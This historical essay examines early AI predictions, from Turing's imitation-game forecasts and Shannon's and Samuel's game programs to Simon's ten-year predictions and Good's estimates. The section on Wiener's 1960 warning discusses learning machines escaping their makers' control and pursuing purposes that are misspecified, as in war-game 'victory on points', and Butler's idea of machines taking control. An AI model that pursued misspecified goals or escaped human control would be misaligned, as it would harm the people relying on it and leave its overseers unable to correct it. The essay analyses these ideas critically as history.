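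In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing also said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He gave no date and did not say what would count as control, so this forecast is about as hard to test as Butler's. It is also uncertain how literally he meant it. In June 1949, a Catholic priest and an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* had used Butler's story to warn scientists away from Turing's research, and Gonçalves thinks Turing's references to Butler were an ironic reply with a serious point.

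In January 1952 the BBC broadcast *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion among Turing, Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge. Turing said it would be "at least 100 years", so 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood any chance in his test with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* and concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000.

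This is consistent with the 1950 forecast because the two are about different levels of performance. As an invented example, suppose that an interrogator can ask eight questions in five minutes, and that a machine has a 1 in 20 chance of giving itself away on each one. The machine will get through all eight about 66 per cent of the time, leaving the interrogator to guess. The interrogator will then be right about 67 per cent of the time overall, so the machine meets the 1950 standard. If the same interrogator has an hour and asks 96 questions, the machine will get through them all less than 1 per cent of the time. A questioner like Newman, who knew computers well, would also ask harder questions than an average interrogator.

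Turing could therefore, without contradiction, expect the limited success by about 2000 and a machine that could pass under unrestricted questioning only after 2052. Proudfoot is right if passing the test means meeting the harder standard, but Turing still made a forecast for about 2000. His May 1951 talk is harder to reconcile with the broadcast. He may have had a short examination in mind in 1951, or he may have become more cautious by the following January.

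### Was the test a thought experiment?

Gonçalves (2024) doubts that Turing intended the imitation game as a practical test. He reads it as a thought experiment of the kind the physicist Ernst Mach described, in which one varies the conditions step by step and sees whether one's expectations change. For example, one can imagine a stone falling from higher and higher above the earth. It doesn't seem reasonable for the earth's attraction to stop at any height, so one comes to see that the moon is falling towards the earth too.

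Turing varied who was imitating whom. A man imitates a woman, a machine takes the man's place, one machine imitates another, and finally a machine competes with a man. Readers who accept that a man can imitate a woman and that a computer can imitate other machines may find it harder to insist that a computer could never imitate a person. Gonçalves also thinks the 70 per cent figure expressed the cultural change that Turing predicted in his forecast about language. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile or a giggle, and said Turing had intended it as propaganda.

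Gonçalves's reading of the game as a thought experiment explains why Turing kept changing it and left out details that an experimenter would need. But the game can still be a real experiment in Turing's forecast. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". He also estimated the storage and labour required, which would be odd if the game were only an illustration. Gonçalves himself wrote in 2025 that Turing's fifty-year project had taken more than seventy years, which makes sense only if Turing's prediction had a date.

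Other writers, including the philosopher Ned Block and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, have treated the test as a definition of thinking or intelligence. In his introduction to the 1950 paper, Copeland objects that Turing called the test only a "criterion". Turing also allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike a person's that it would fail. Failure would therefore not show that a machine doesn't think, though success might be enough to show that it does.

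The difference matters because of an objection that Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy published in 1956. They imagined a machine with a stored response to every possible input, much like Torres Quevedo's phonographs. It would pass the test without thinking. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so this example would be enough to refute one. Copeland replies that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the real world, where no machine could store and search such a table in a reasonable time. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman had made the same point about searching every possible game of chess.

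There is also a dispute about which machines may take the test. In 1951 Turing said that arranging a machine's training so that it simply built up a structure its makers had intended would be cheating, almost as bad as "having a man inside the machine". Gonçalves infers that a machine prepared specially for the test does not qualify, and that nobody had run a genuine test as of 2024. But Turing said in the 1952 broadcast that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, and in 1950 he forecast that people would be able to program computers "to make them play the imitation game", which seems hard to do without preparing them for it.

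## What the first chess and checkers programs were thought to show, 1948 to 1962

While Turing was moving from chess to conversation, Shannon was making the case for chess at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey. Shannon dated his paper October 1948 and first presented it in March 1949, a year before it appeared in print.

### Shannon's case for chess

Shannon considered chess the ideal problem to start with, for four reasons. Its rules are exact, and it is hard enough to be interesting without being hopeless. Its separate squares, pieces and moves suit a digital computer, which stores everything as separate numbers. Finally, most people believed that skilful play required thinking, so a machine that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by "thinking".

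Shannon's claim was hard to dispute. Anyone who believes that good chess requires thinking, and then loses to a machine, must either give up the belief or credit the machine with thought. Shannon did not say which he would choose, and neither choice would show whether the machine could do any other work.

Shannon's figure of 10^120 possible continuations is a rough estimate. He assumed 30 legal moves per turn, so a move by White and a reply by Black give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, and (10^3)^40 = 10^120. The rounding alone makes the result nearly 70 times too big, though no conclusion depends on it. The figure counts sequences of moves, and many sequences lead to the same position. Shannon estimated the number of positions at about 10^43, and considered a machine with a dictionary that gave the right move for each one.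 Such a machine would be a chess version of Torres Quevedo's phonographs, and equally impossible to build.

Shannon calculated that a type A program, which examined every line to a depth of three moves by each side, would have about 10^9 positions to score. At one microsecond per position, a speed he called very optimistic, each move would take more than 16 minutes. The program would still play weakly because it would stop analyzing a line at that depth, even in the middle of an exchange.

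For type B he proposed two additions:

- **A test for quiet positions.** If a less valuable piece is attacking a more valuable one, for example, the position is too unsettled to score, and the program looks further ahead, up to about ten moves.
- **A rating for each legal move.** Checks, captures and attacks get high ratings even when they look bad at first, because they leave the opponent few good replies. The program demands a higher rating the deeper it goes, so it follows fewer and fewer lines.

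Shannon expected a program of this kind to play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed. It would not make the mistakes people make through laziness or overconfidence, but it would lack their flexibility, imagination and ability to learn. He compared its play to a beginner's, with a few principles and tremendous energy for calculation but no experience. He also advised against designing the strategy "in our own image", since computers calculate well but are poor at recognising familiar situations. The advice was sensible engineering, but following it makes a chess victory weaker evidence of thought, because the program may only show that chess can be won without using the human method.

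Of the three claims about games, Shannon made only the transfer claim. Besides telephone routing and translation, his list of further problems included designing electrical filters, making decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrating a melody. He called all of them "possible developments in the immediate future". He argued that these problems resemble chess because they call for trial and error and have better and worse answers. He did not expect the chess program itself to orchestrate a melody, so he was not making the sufficiency claim. He also did not treat progress at chess as a measure of how near general intelligence was, and he expressed doubts about general intelligence in 1961 and 1963.

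### Whether a machine can outplay its designer

A common objection to all such projects was that a machine can do only what its designer has put into it, and so can never be better than the designer. Shannon's partial answer was that the designer could in principle calculate every move the program would make, and so play just as well, but this would take far too long. Given equal time, the machine might well play the stronger game. A passage in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), which also appears to be Shannon's, adds that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken the machine's play.

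In Shannon's account the machine wins by speed, while everything it knows about chess still comes from the designer. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who studied self-regulating machines, asked a harder question in the title of an article that ashby.info lists under 1952: "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" His answer was yes. An editor's introduction to Ashby (1956) summarises the reasoning behind it:

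1. Producing a set of possible moves or answers is easy and takes little intelligence.
2. Selecting the right ones from the set is the hard part.
3. A designer can build a machine to do the selecting, and so get more selection done than the designer could do alone.
4. To the extent that intelligence consists of selection, the machine can therefore show more intelligence than its designer.

Suppose a designer does not know whether a bishop is worth more than a knight. The designer can write a program that plays thousands of games against itself with different values for the two pieces and keeps the values that win most often. The designer decides what counts as success and uses the results of the games to set the values.

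This shows that the objection is wrong in principle. It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond games, because the machine needs a reliable test of success that is easy to apply. Chess has one, but for a clerk's task such as deciding whether a form makes sense, writing the test may be as hard as doing the task.

Shannon had considered a program that adjusted its own weights based on the results of its games, but had not found a practical method. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found one for checkers.

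### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Samuel chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. He had a program playing in 1952, completed a version that learned in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two learning methods, both added to the same basic player.

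The basic player used minimax. It usually looked at least three single moves ahead and continued while captures were pending, up to a limit of 20 moves. Samuel generally limited it to about 30 seconds a move. Its evaluation function counted the pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men, and added other features of the position, each multiplied by a weight.

One method was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games, each with the score it had found by looking ahead. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, it got the benefit of a six-move search with little more computation than a three-move one. It then stored the new score, so a search in a later game could effectively reach nine moves.

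To save space, the program discarded positions it rarely used. Samuel gave each stored position an age, which rose as play went on and halved whenever the program used the position, and the program deleted any position that reached a set age. By 1959 it had about 53,000 positions on tape. It played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it "a rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

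The program also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction, and he wrote that several early attempts at learning failed because he had not properly allowed for it. His example was two kings against one, which is nearly always a win. Once the program had stored all such positions as won, every move would lead to a winning score, and the program would have no basis for choosing the one that led directly to the win. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move of delay, which made the program favor quick wins and slow losses.

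The other method, which Samuel called generalization, adjusted the weights in the evaluation function. A flaw in the function matters less if the program looks further ahead before using it. The score found by looking ahead is therefore a better guide than the score of the position on the board, and the program can use the difference between them to correct its weights before the game is over. It did so as follows:

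1. The program scores the position at its current turn and saves the result.
2. At its next turn it looks ahead from the new position and finds a second score.
3. It subtracts the saved score from the new one. Samuel called the difference delta. A negative delta suggests that the earlier position was worse than the program had judged, or that it chose a bad move.
4. For each feature, the program keeps a running figure between −1 and +1. The figure moves towards +1 if the feature had the same sign as delta, and towards −1 if it had the opposite sign.
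5. The feature with the largest figure gets a fixed maximum weight, and the program scales the other weights down according to their figures.

Here is one adjustment with invented numbers. The program had more freedom to move than its opponent but less control of the centre. Both features have a running figure of 0.20. The saved score, in simplified units, was +2, and the score from looking ahead is −7, so delta is −9. Freedom to move had counted in the program's favour, which turned out to be misleading, while control of the centre had correctly counted against it. Early in learning, each comparison moves a figure one-sixteenth of the way towards +1 or −1:

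freedom to move: 0.20 − (1 + 0.20)/16 = 0.125

control of the centre: 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25

Every weight was a power of 2. In Samuel's table of weights after 42 games, a figure of 0.45 corresponds to a weight of 2^18, 0.40 to 2^16 and 0.10 to 2^4. The rule in his text would give a much narrower spread, so this example follows the table. On the table's scale, the weights for freedom to move and for the centre both started at 2^8, or 256. If the leading feature's figure has not changed, the weight for freedom to move falls to 2^5, or 32, and the weight for the centre rises to 2^10, or 1,024.

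A single comparison can therefore make one of two equal weights 32 times as large as the other. This may help explain why Samuel found the early learning erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the top weight at some point in the first 28 games. As a feature accumulated more comparisons, each one moved its figure less, down to 1/256 of the way.

Samuel noticed that a program using this method could make its two scores agree perfectly by measuring something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by requiring the program to count pieces and by setting the sign and weight of that count himself. If he had reversed the sign, he wrote, the program would have learned to play "a better and better give-away game", in which players try to lose their pieces.

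The program practised by playing against a copy of itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to push it towards a different way of playing. This was the kind of selection Ashby had in mind. After the first 28 games, people who played against the program called it a better-than-average player, although it still could not win with two kings against one.

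Samuel concluded that a computer can learn, in 8 to 10 hours of play, to beat the person who programmed it. This was an experimental answer to Ashby's question, though the standard was low. Samuel admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the programmer was "not a very good checker player".

He also wrote in 1959 that his principles of learning applied to many other situations. But he did not think the program was generally intelligent or close to it. His method needed new programming for every application. He thought machines that could learn anything might come from networks resembling nerve cells, but that practical ones were a long way off.

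### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, whom an IBM publication described as a former Connecticut champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, from the University of Alberta, disputes both descriptions. Nealey called himself a master, but his tournament results did not support this. He did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won that event. He had not played in the US championship, and apparently made his reputation by beating local players.

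One mistake by Nealey decided the game. According to the weblog brainwagon, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, judged the position virtually drawn until Nealey moved a piece from square 32 to square 27. After that move, Chinook could find a certain win for Samuel's program. The mistake was not obvious, since the blogger's own program chose the same move after searching 18 single moves ahead.

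Games against stronger opponents are better evidence of how well Samuel's checkers program played. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, though he drew a hurried game in person. Samuel reported in 1967 that the program still could not outplay masters. His hopes for a better method of scoring positions also failed. In an unfinished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. III* (1983), Samuel recalls that even players below master strength learned to lead the program into positions it played very badly. He now considered its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had much merit.

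The Nealey game showed that a learning program could sometimes beat a competent player. People who took it as a victory over a master overestimated how far machines had advanced, even at checkers.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Two years before the Nealey game, Samuel's program was already at the centre of a dispute about whether people could keep control of machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that the journal *Science* printed on 6 May, used IBM's checkers program as his main example. His argument was roughly this:

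1. A learning machine can surpass its maker and use strategies that the maker did not foresee.
2. Machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so a correction may come too late.
3. A machine pursues the purpose that people put into it, which may differ from what they want.
4. If people cannot intervene in time, they had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

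Wiener also thought that more capable machines were bringing the world closer to the machine rule Butler had predicted. He gave no date for this, and declined even to predict when a machine would play master chess.

Samuel's results support Wiener's premise that learning machines can develop unforeseen strategies. But checkers is poor evidence for his further claim that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel could not predict his program's moves or which weights it would settle on, but he could stop it, restore its earlier weights or rewrite it.

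The premise about speed is meant to close this gap, since an off switch doesn't help someone who learns too late that they need it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Whether this applies depends on the machine. Samuel's program took half a minute over a move, and a bad move harmed nobody. Wiener's example of a factory that bankrupts its owner by making too many bottles is also weak, because the owner had six months to check his stock. His argument is stronger for machines that might decide when to launch missiles, because nobody could undo the result.

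The premise about purposes also applies to military machines. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" but the country might not survive. Samuel's own paper contains some harmless versions of this problem. Reversing one sign would have made his program steadily better at losing. In his example of two kings against one, a program that looked only for winning positions could keep making moves without finishing the game.

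Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report of the time, whose headline has IBM experts saying that electronic brains were no threat. Samuel's main points, as Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* gives them, were these:

- A machine has no will, and unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".
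- Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.
- Anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

The claim that nothing comes out except what went in can mean two things. One is that every result follows from the program and the data. This is true of Samuel's program, but Wiener could accept it, because a program can produce results that its author did not foresee. The other is that the programmer already knew whatever came out, which Samuel's 1959 paper contradicts. He gave the program a list of features without knowing their correct weights or even their correct signs, and it worked out values that helped it beat him.

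His point about intentions concedes more than he may have realised, because Wiener expected trouble from the subsidiary intentions. A programmer who intends only to maximise the output of bottles also unintentionally gives the machine the subsidiary aim of filling the warehouse. The machine needs no will of its own for this to happen. Wiener's examples from folklore, such as the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water, likewise depend on magic that follows instructions too literally.

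Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical view of people would not have troubled everyone. Tesla had believed that his actions were only responses to outside stimuli, and Turing had seen no good evidence that people do not obey laws of behaviour. Someone with these views could accept the mechanical view and still think machines might come to have intentions in whatever sense people do.

Samuel had a good answer to one part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave has wishes of his own before his master gives any orders. The checkers program had nothing like these wishes, and Wiener did not explain how greater skill would produce them. The comparison therefore gives little support to Butler's prediction, but Wiener's warning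 about speed and badly chosen purposes does not depend on it.

Wiener's warning was a conditional forecast. He expected bad results when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene and its instructions do not fully capture what they want. He gave no deadline or probability, but one can look for cases that meet the conditions, and some of the most relevant evidence dates from 2026. In the *U.S. News & World Report* interview "Machines Smarter Than Men?", he said that machines could get the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

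Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that the dangers of machines were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which Samuel thought was still true. Wiener's 1960 warning was close to this, since a badly chosen purpose is a human mistake that a machine carries out.

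## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions, 1957 to 1965

Shannon and Samuel used games mainly to test computing methods. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wanted a chess program that would also explain how people think. In 1957 Simon and Newell were confident enough in this work to predict that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and later won the Nobel prize in economics. Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. Newell took up the subject in the autumn of 1954, after hearing a talk about a program that learned to recognise letters. Simon (1997) writes in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, that Newell always called this his "conversion experience".

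### Why chess seemed to reach the core of thought

*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) explains that Newell started with chess because people considered it a difficult form of thought. He published a design for a chess machine in 1955, describing it as a way to learn what kinds of programs could handle "ultracomplicated problems" in general.

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They reasoned that chess has no dice or hidden cards, so only the players' minds decide the result. Neither player can understand a position completely, but each can analyse it well enough to hope to outthink the other. Two centuries of close study had not exhausted the game.

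Muehlhauser (2016), in an earlier study for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the belief behind this. The first AI researchers thought that a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, then apply them to other work. This is a strong form of the transfer claim, and it comes close to the sufficiency claim, since a champion program built on those principles would need only knowledge of other subjects to do well at them.

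Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. This is good evidence that chess talent is a poor measure of a person's other talents, but weaker evidence about machines, because even an otherwise unexceptional chess master can hold a conversation, cook dinner and learn a clerk's job. The belief's more serious weakness was that a machine might win at chess without using human methods, as with the design Shannon recommended, and its success would then reveal little about human thought.

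### The 1958 chess program

Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore tried to make their program play as people do. They wrote it in 1957 and 1958, and it became known as NSS, after their initials. They organised it around goals such as king safety, material (having at least as many valuable pieces as the opponent), control of the centre, and development, which means bringing pieces off their starting squares. It chose a move roughly as follows:

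1. The program listed the goals that mattered in the current position, with the most important first.
2. Each goal had its own routine, which proposed moves that would serve that goal and ignored all the others.
3. The program looked ahead from each proposed move. It followed only continuations that bore on its goals, and stopped when the position was quiet enough to judge.
4. It judged the result separately for each goal. It compared moves on the most important goal first, and used the next goal only to break a tie.
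5. It could accept the first move that met a set standard, without looking for the best one.

Suppose each side has opened by moving its queen's pawn two squares. White's routine for the centre proposes moving the king's pawn two squares. Looking ahead, the program finds that this would lose a pawn, because Black's pawn can capture it and White has no piece ready to recapture. The routine can then propose moving a knight to c3, where it guards the square the king's pawn would move to. The knight move loses no material and also helps development.

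NSS searches selectively, examining only the legal moves that its routines propose. This keeps the tree small, but the program will miss a winning move that serves none of its listed goals. Shannon's formula added everything into one score, so enough small advantages could outweigh a lost pawn, whereas in NSS no amount of control over the centre could make up for losing one.

NSS did not play well. Laird and Rosenbloom write that it "never did remarkably well", though it was among the first programs to use alpha-beta pruning. Hans Berliner, a world correspondence chess champion who later wrote chess programs, recalled that it never played a tournament game. In the same recollection, reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says it showed serious weaknesses even against people whose admirers called them champions of some kind.

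One result of the work on the human-like program did help a much stronger chess machine, HiTech, which used the kind of fast search that the program's makers had tried to avoid. Newell had worked out that only 4,000 to 5,000 different moves can ever occur in chess, counting each move of a given piece from one square to another once. In 1958 this was too many to store in advance. Laird and Rosenbloom report that about twenty years later, a chance conversation about the figure led to special hardware for HiTech that checked all of these moves at the same time.

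### The General Problem Solver

While chess was proving difficult, the three men had written a program for an easier task. The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic and produced its first on 9 August 1956. It worked backwards from the theorem, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. But all its methods and knowledge were specific to logic, just as those of NSS were to chess. The next step was to build one program that could work in many fields.

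The idea for the General Problem Solver came from a workshop in the summer of 1957. Newell and Simon had recorded one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems, and from that record they extracted a method they called means-ends analysis. The problem solver compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and recalls an action that usually reduces differences of that kind. It takes the action and compares again. If the action isn't yet possible, making it possible becomes a new, smaller goal.

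Newell, Shaw and Simon built this method into the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, described that December. One of its standard exercises was to turn the first of these logical statements into the second:

start: R and (if not P, then Q)

goal: (Q or P) and R

The letters stand for any statements, and the program may use only fixed rules that preserve the meaning. The end of its working appears in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, and the whole solution runs like this:

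1. R is on the left at the start and on the right in the goal. A rule allows the two halves to change places, which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The left half now contains "if … then", where the goal has "or". The program considers one rule, finds that preparing to use it would be no easier than the problem it already has, and drops it. Another rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
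3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The program swaps them and reaches the goal.

This method also applies outside logic. A person who needs to be in another city can notice that the difference is distance, recall that trains reduce distance, and set the smaller goal of getting to the station. Simon writes that GPS could solve problems in several fields once someone gave it a description of the problem, a set of permitted actions, and information about which actions reduced which differences.

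This made GPS more general than any chess program, since a user could change its task without rewriting its method. But the user had to do much of the thinking. The three lists are short and exact for a logic puzzle. To have GPS handle a misfiled invoice, though, someone would have to list the ways an invoice can go astray and what to do about each, which would solve most of the problem. Simon writes in his memoir that GPS also tended to generate smaller and smaller goals, with no way to return control to the main goal.

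### The speech of 14 November 1957

Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh when GPS was only a few months old as an idea and NSS was still in progress. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how much stock a factory should hold. The speech appeared in print early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which is why some writers date the predictions to 1958. According to a note in the paper, Simon presented it but both men produced its content, so the predictions are also Newell's, although people usually attribute them to Simon alone.

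The weblog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts. Simon began by dividing problems into two kinds. People can state a well-structured problem explicitly in numbers, and can solve it with known methods that a computer has time to carry out. All other problems are ill-structured, for any of three reasons:

- The important elements may be words or symbols instead of numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy.
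- The goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of an educational system.
- There may be no workable method of calculation. Simon thought this was true of most practical problems.

Operations research had so far dealt with well-structured problems, which Simon associated with the factory manager and the production-scheduling clerk. Executives still settled most of their important questions by judgment and intuition. He told his audience that this was about to change, because researchers were discovering the heuristics that people use on ill-structured problems and were programming computers to use them too. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

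1. A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. In psychology, "most theories" will "take the form of computer programs", or of statements about such programs.

The deadline was November 1967. Simon gave no probabilities, and the four predictions differ a good deal in how easily anyone could check them. The chess prediction is the clearest, since the world has one recognised champion. Its condition is reasonable, because officials could have kept a strong machine out of the championship. But it also means that a ban would have excused the forecast even if no machine was good enough to compete. A match against the champion outside the official competition would have been a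 safer criterion. (The condition turned out not to matter, because no program came near the title by 1967.)

The other three predictions depend on people's judgment. Mathematicians would have to agree that a theorem was important as well as new. The music prediction doesn't specify how many critics must approve. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading this prediction had nearly come true when he made it. The psychology prediction was about how psychologists would write, so it could fail because they disliked computers, however good the programs were.

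Simon then said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that their abilities would grow rapidly. He predicted that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

This last prediction is the one about general intelligence, and it has no date. Muehlhauser finds its meaning unclear, but thinks that next to the ten-year predictions it sounds like an expectation of highly general machines within a few decades. It also specifies the range of problems machines would handle, but not how well they would handle them. A machine that could attempt every kind of problem people have worked on would fulfill the prediction as worded, even if it did most of them badly. Simon probably meant more than that, but anyone scoring the forecast would have to guess how much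 more.

### From existing programs to a ten-year date

Simon admitted that his assertions were very strong and that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". His argument went roughly like this:

1. People solve ill-structured problems with heuristics.
2. Computers can use heuristics too. The Logic Theorist finds proofs, another program has learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one plays a fair game of checkers, and several know the rudiments of chess. One even designs small electric motors from customers' specifications.
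3. Intuition, insight and learning are therefore no longer exclusive to people.
4. Research is moving quickly.
5. Within ten years, computers will reach the four goals, and at some later time they will handle the whole range of human problems.

The third step stretches the evidence, because a program can learn two letters without having anything like a person's ability to learn. But the weakest step is from the fourth to the fifth. To get from the speed of research to a date, a forecaster also needs to know how far there is to go. Simon's programs could handle the rudiments of chess and his target was the very top of the game, but the speech included no estimate of the distance between them. Turing had at least worked out how much storage and labour his program might need.

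Faster computers could not have covered that distance alone. If they doubled in speed every two years, they would be 32 times as fast after ten years. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so that is not quite enough to search one move deeper by brute force. Most of the improvement would have had to come from better heuristics, and nobody knew how many a champion needs or how long it would take to find them. Newell had been more careful in 1955, when he wrote that the mechanisms in his design "are so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work".

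Success at chess would also not establish the prediction about the whole range of human problems. Chess and finding a proof have exact rules and goals, so they are ill-structured only for the third of Simon's reasons, the lack of a workable method of calculation. A sick-leave policy is ill-structured for all three reasons, and a program that succeeded at chess might still be unable to cope with a goal that nobody can state. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made such differences the basis for much of his attack on the field.

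Some people objected at once, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, also at RAND, who wrote to the journal. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarised him as calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They answered the three charges separately, which was sensible because only time could settle the first, while the other two depended on the evidence they had when they made the predictions.

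Berliner recalls laughing at the chess prediction (he misdates the speech to 1956), because he knew too much about chess and saw nothing in the published work that resembled even master play. His judgment of how far chess programs still had to go was better informed than anything in the speech. When Berliner raised the matter in later years, Simon always replied that such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". That may be so, and it is a defence of making the prediction. But a date chosen to inspire researchers is a target, and other people can learn little from it about when the event will happen.

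### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He made it in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, which he reprinted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Many writers cite only the book, so some put the deadline at 1985. The correct deadline is 1980, twenty years after the essay.

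The sentence is usually quoted alone, but in the essay it is part of an argument about which jobs people would still have. Simon relied on the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, which holds that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. As an invented example, suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or serve 10 customers in an hour, while a person can process 10 invoices or serve 5 customers. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to serve one customer it could process 10 invoices, while the person could process only 2. If the firm doesn't have enough machines to do everything, it does best to put the machines on invoices and the people at the counter.

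Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that required flexible handling of rough surroundings. His examples were some kinds of manual labour, operating earth-moving equipment, some "nonprogrammed" (roughly, ill-structured) problem solving, and services that require meeting face to face. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

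Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been predicting human-level machine intelligence, since he thought people would keep an advantage in so many areas. On this reading, Simon used "capable" loosely and expected machines to remain poor at digging, dealing with customers and handling unfamiliar problems.

The other reading is the literal one, and it fits the wording better. Simon began one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", separating what machines would be able to do from what it would be profitable to have them do. As the example of the invoices shows, people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Simon could therefore have consistently believed that by 1980 machines would be able to do every job and people would still do many of them.

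Under either reading, the sentence does not predict that machines would put everyone out of work. Read literally, it does forecast something very close to general intelligence, including physical skill, and a single ordinary job that no machine could do in 1980 at any price would refute it. The looser reading is much harder to refute, because Simon did not specify how well a machine had to do a job, or at what cost, to count as capable of it.

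## Forecast dates for human-level machines, 1959 to 1978

Simon gave no date for machines that could handle the whole range of human problems, but the British mathematician I. J. Good published four estimates between 1959 and 1970 of when machines would match or surpass human intelligence. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, also published an argument about what would happen next.

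### Good's estimates and the intelligence explosion

Good made his first estimate in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if someone built such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

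That condition makes the forecast weaker than it looks. Good did not say how sure he was of the range. If he gave it two chances in three of being right when the condition held, and "odds on" meant just over one in two, then his overall probability for 1972 to 1989 was only about one in three.

Good gave reasons to expect both slow and fast progress. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons. But he also thought that electronic parts might be a million times as fast within ten years, and that designers can choose what to try, whereas evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind". The figure of 20 years does not follow from these reasons, and Good presented it only as a guess.

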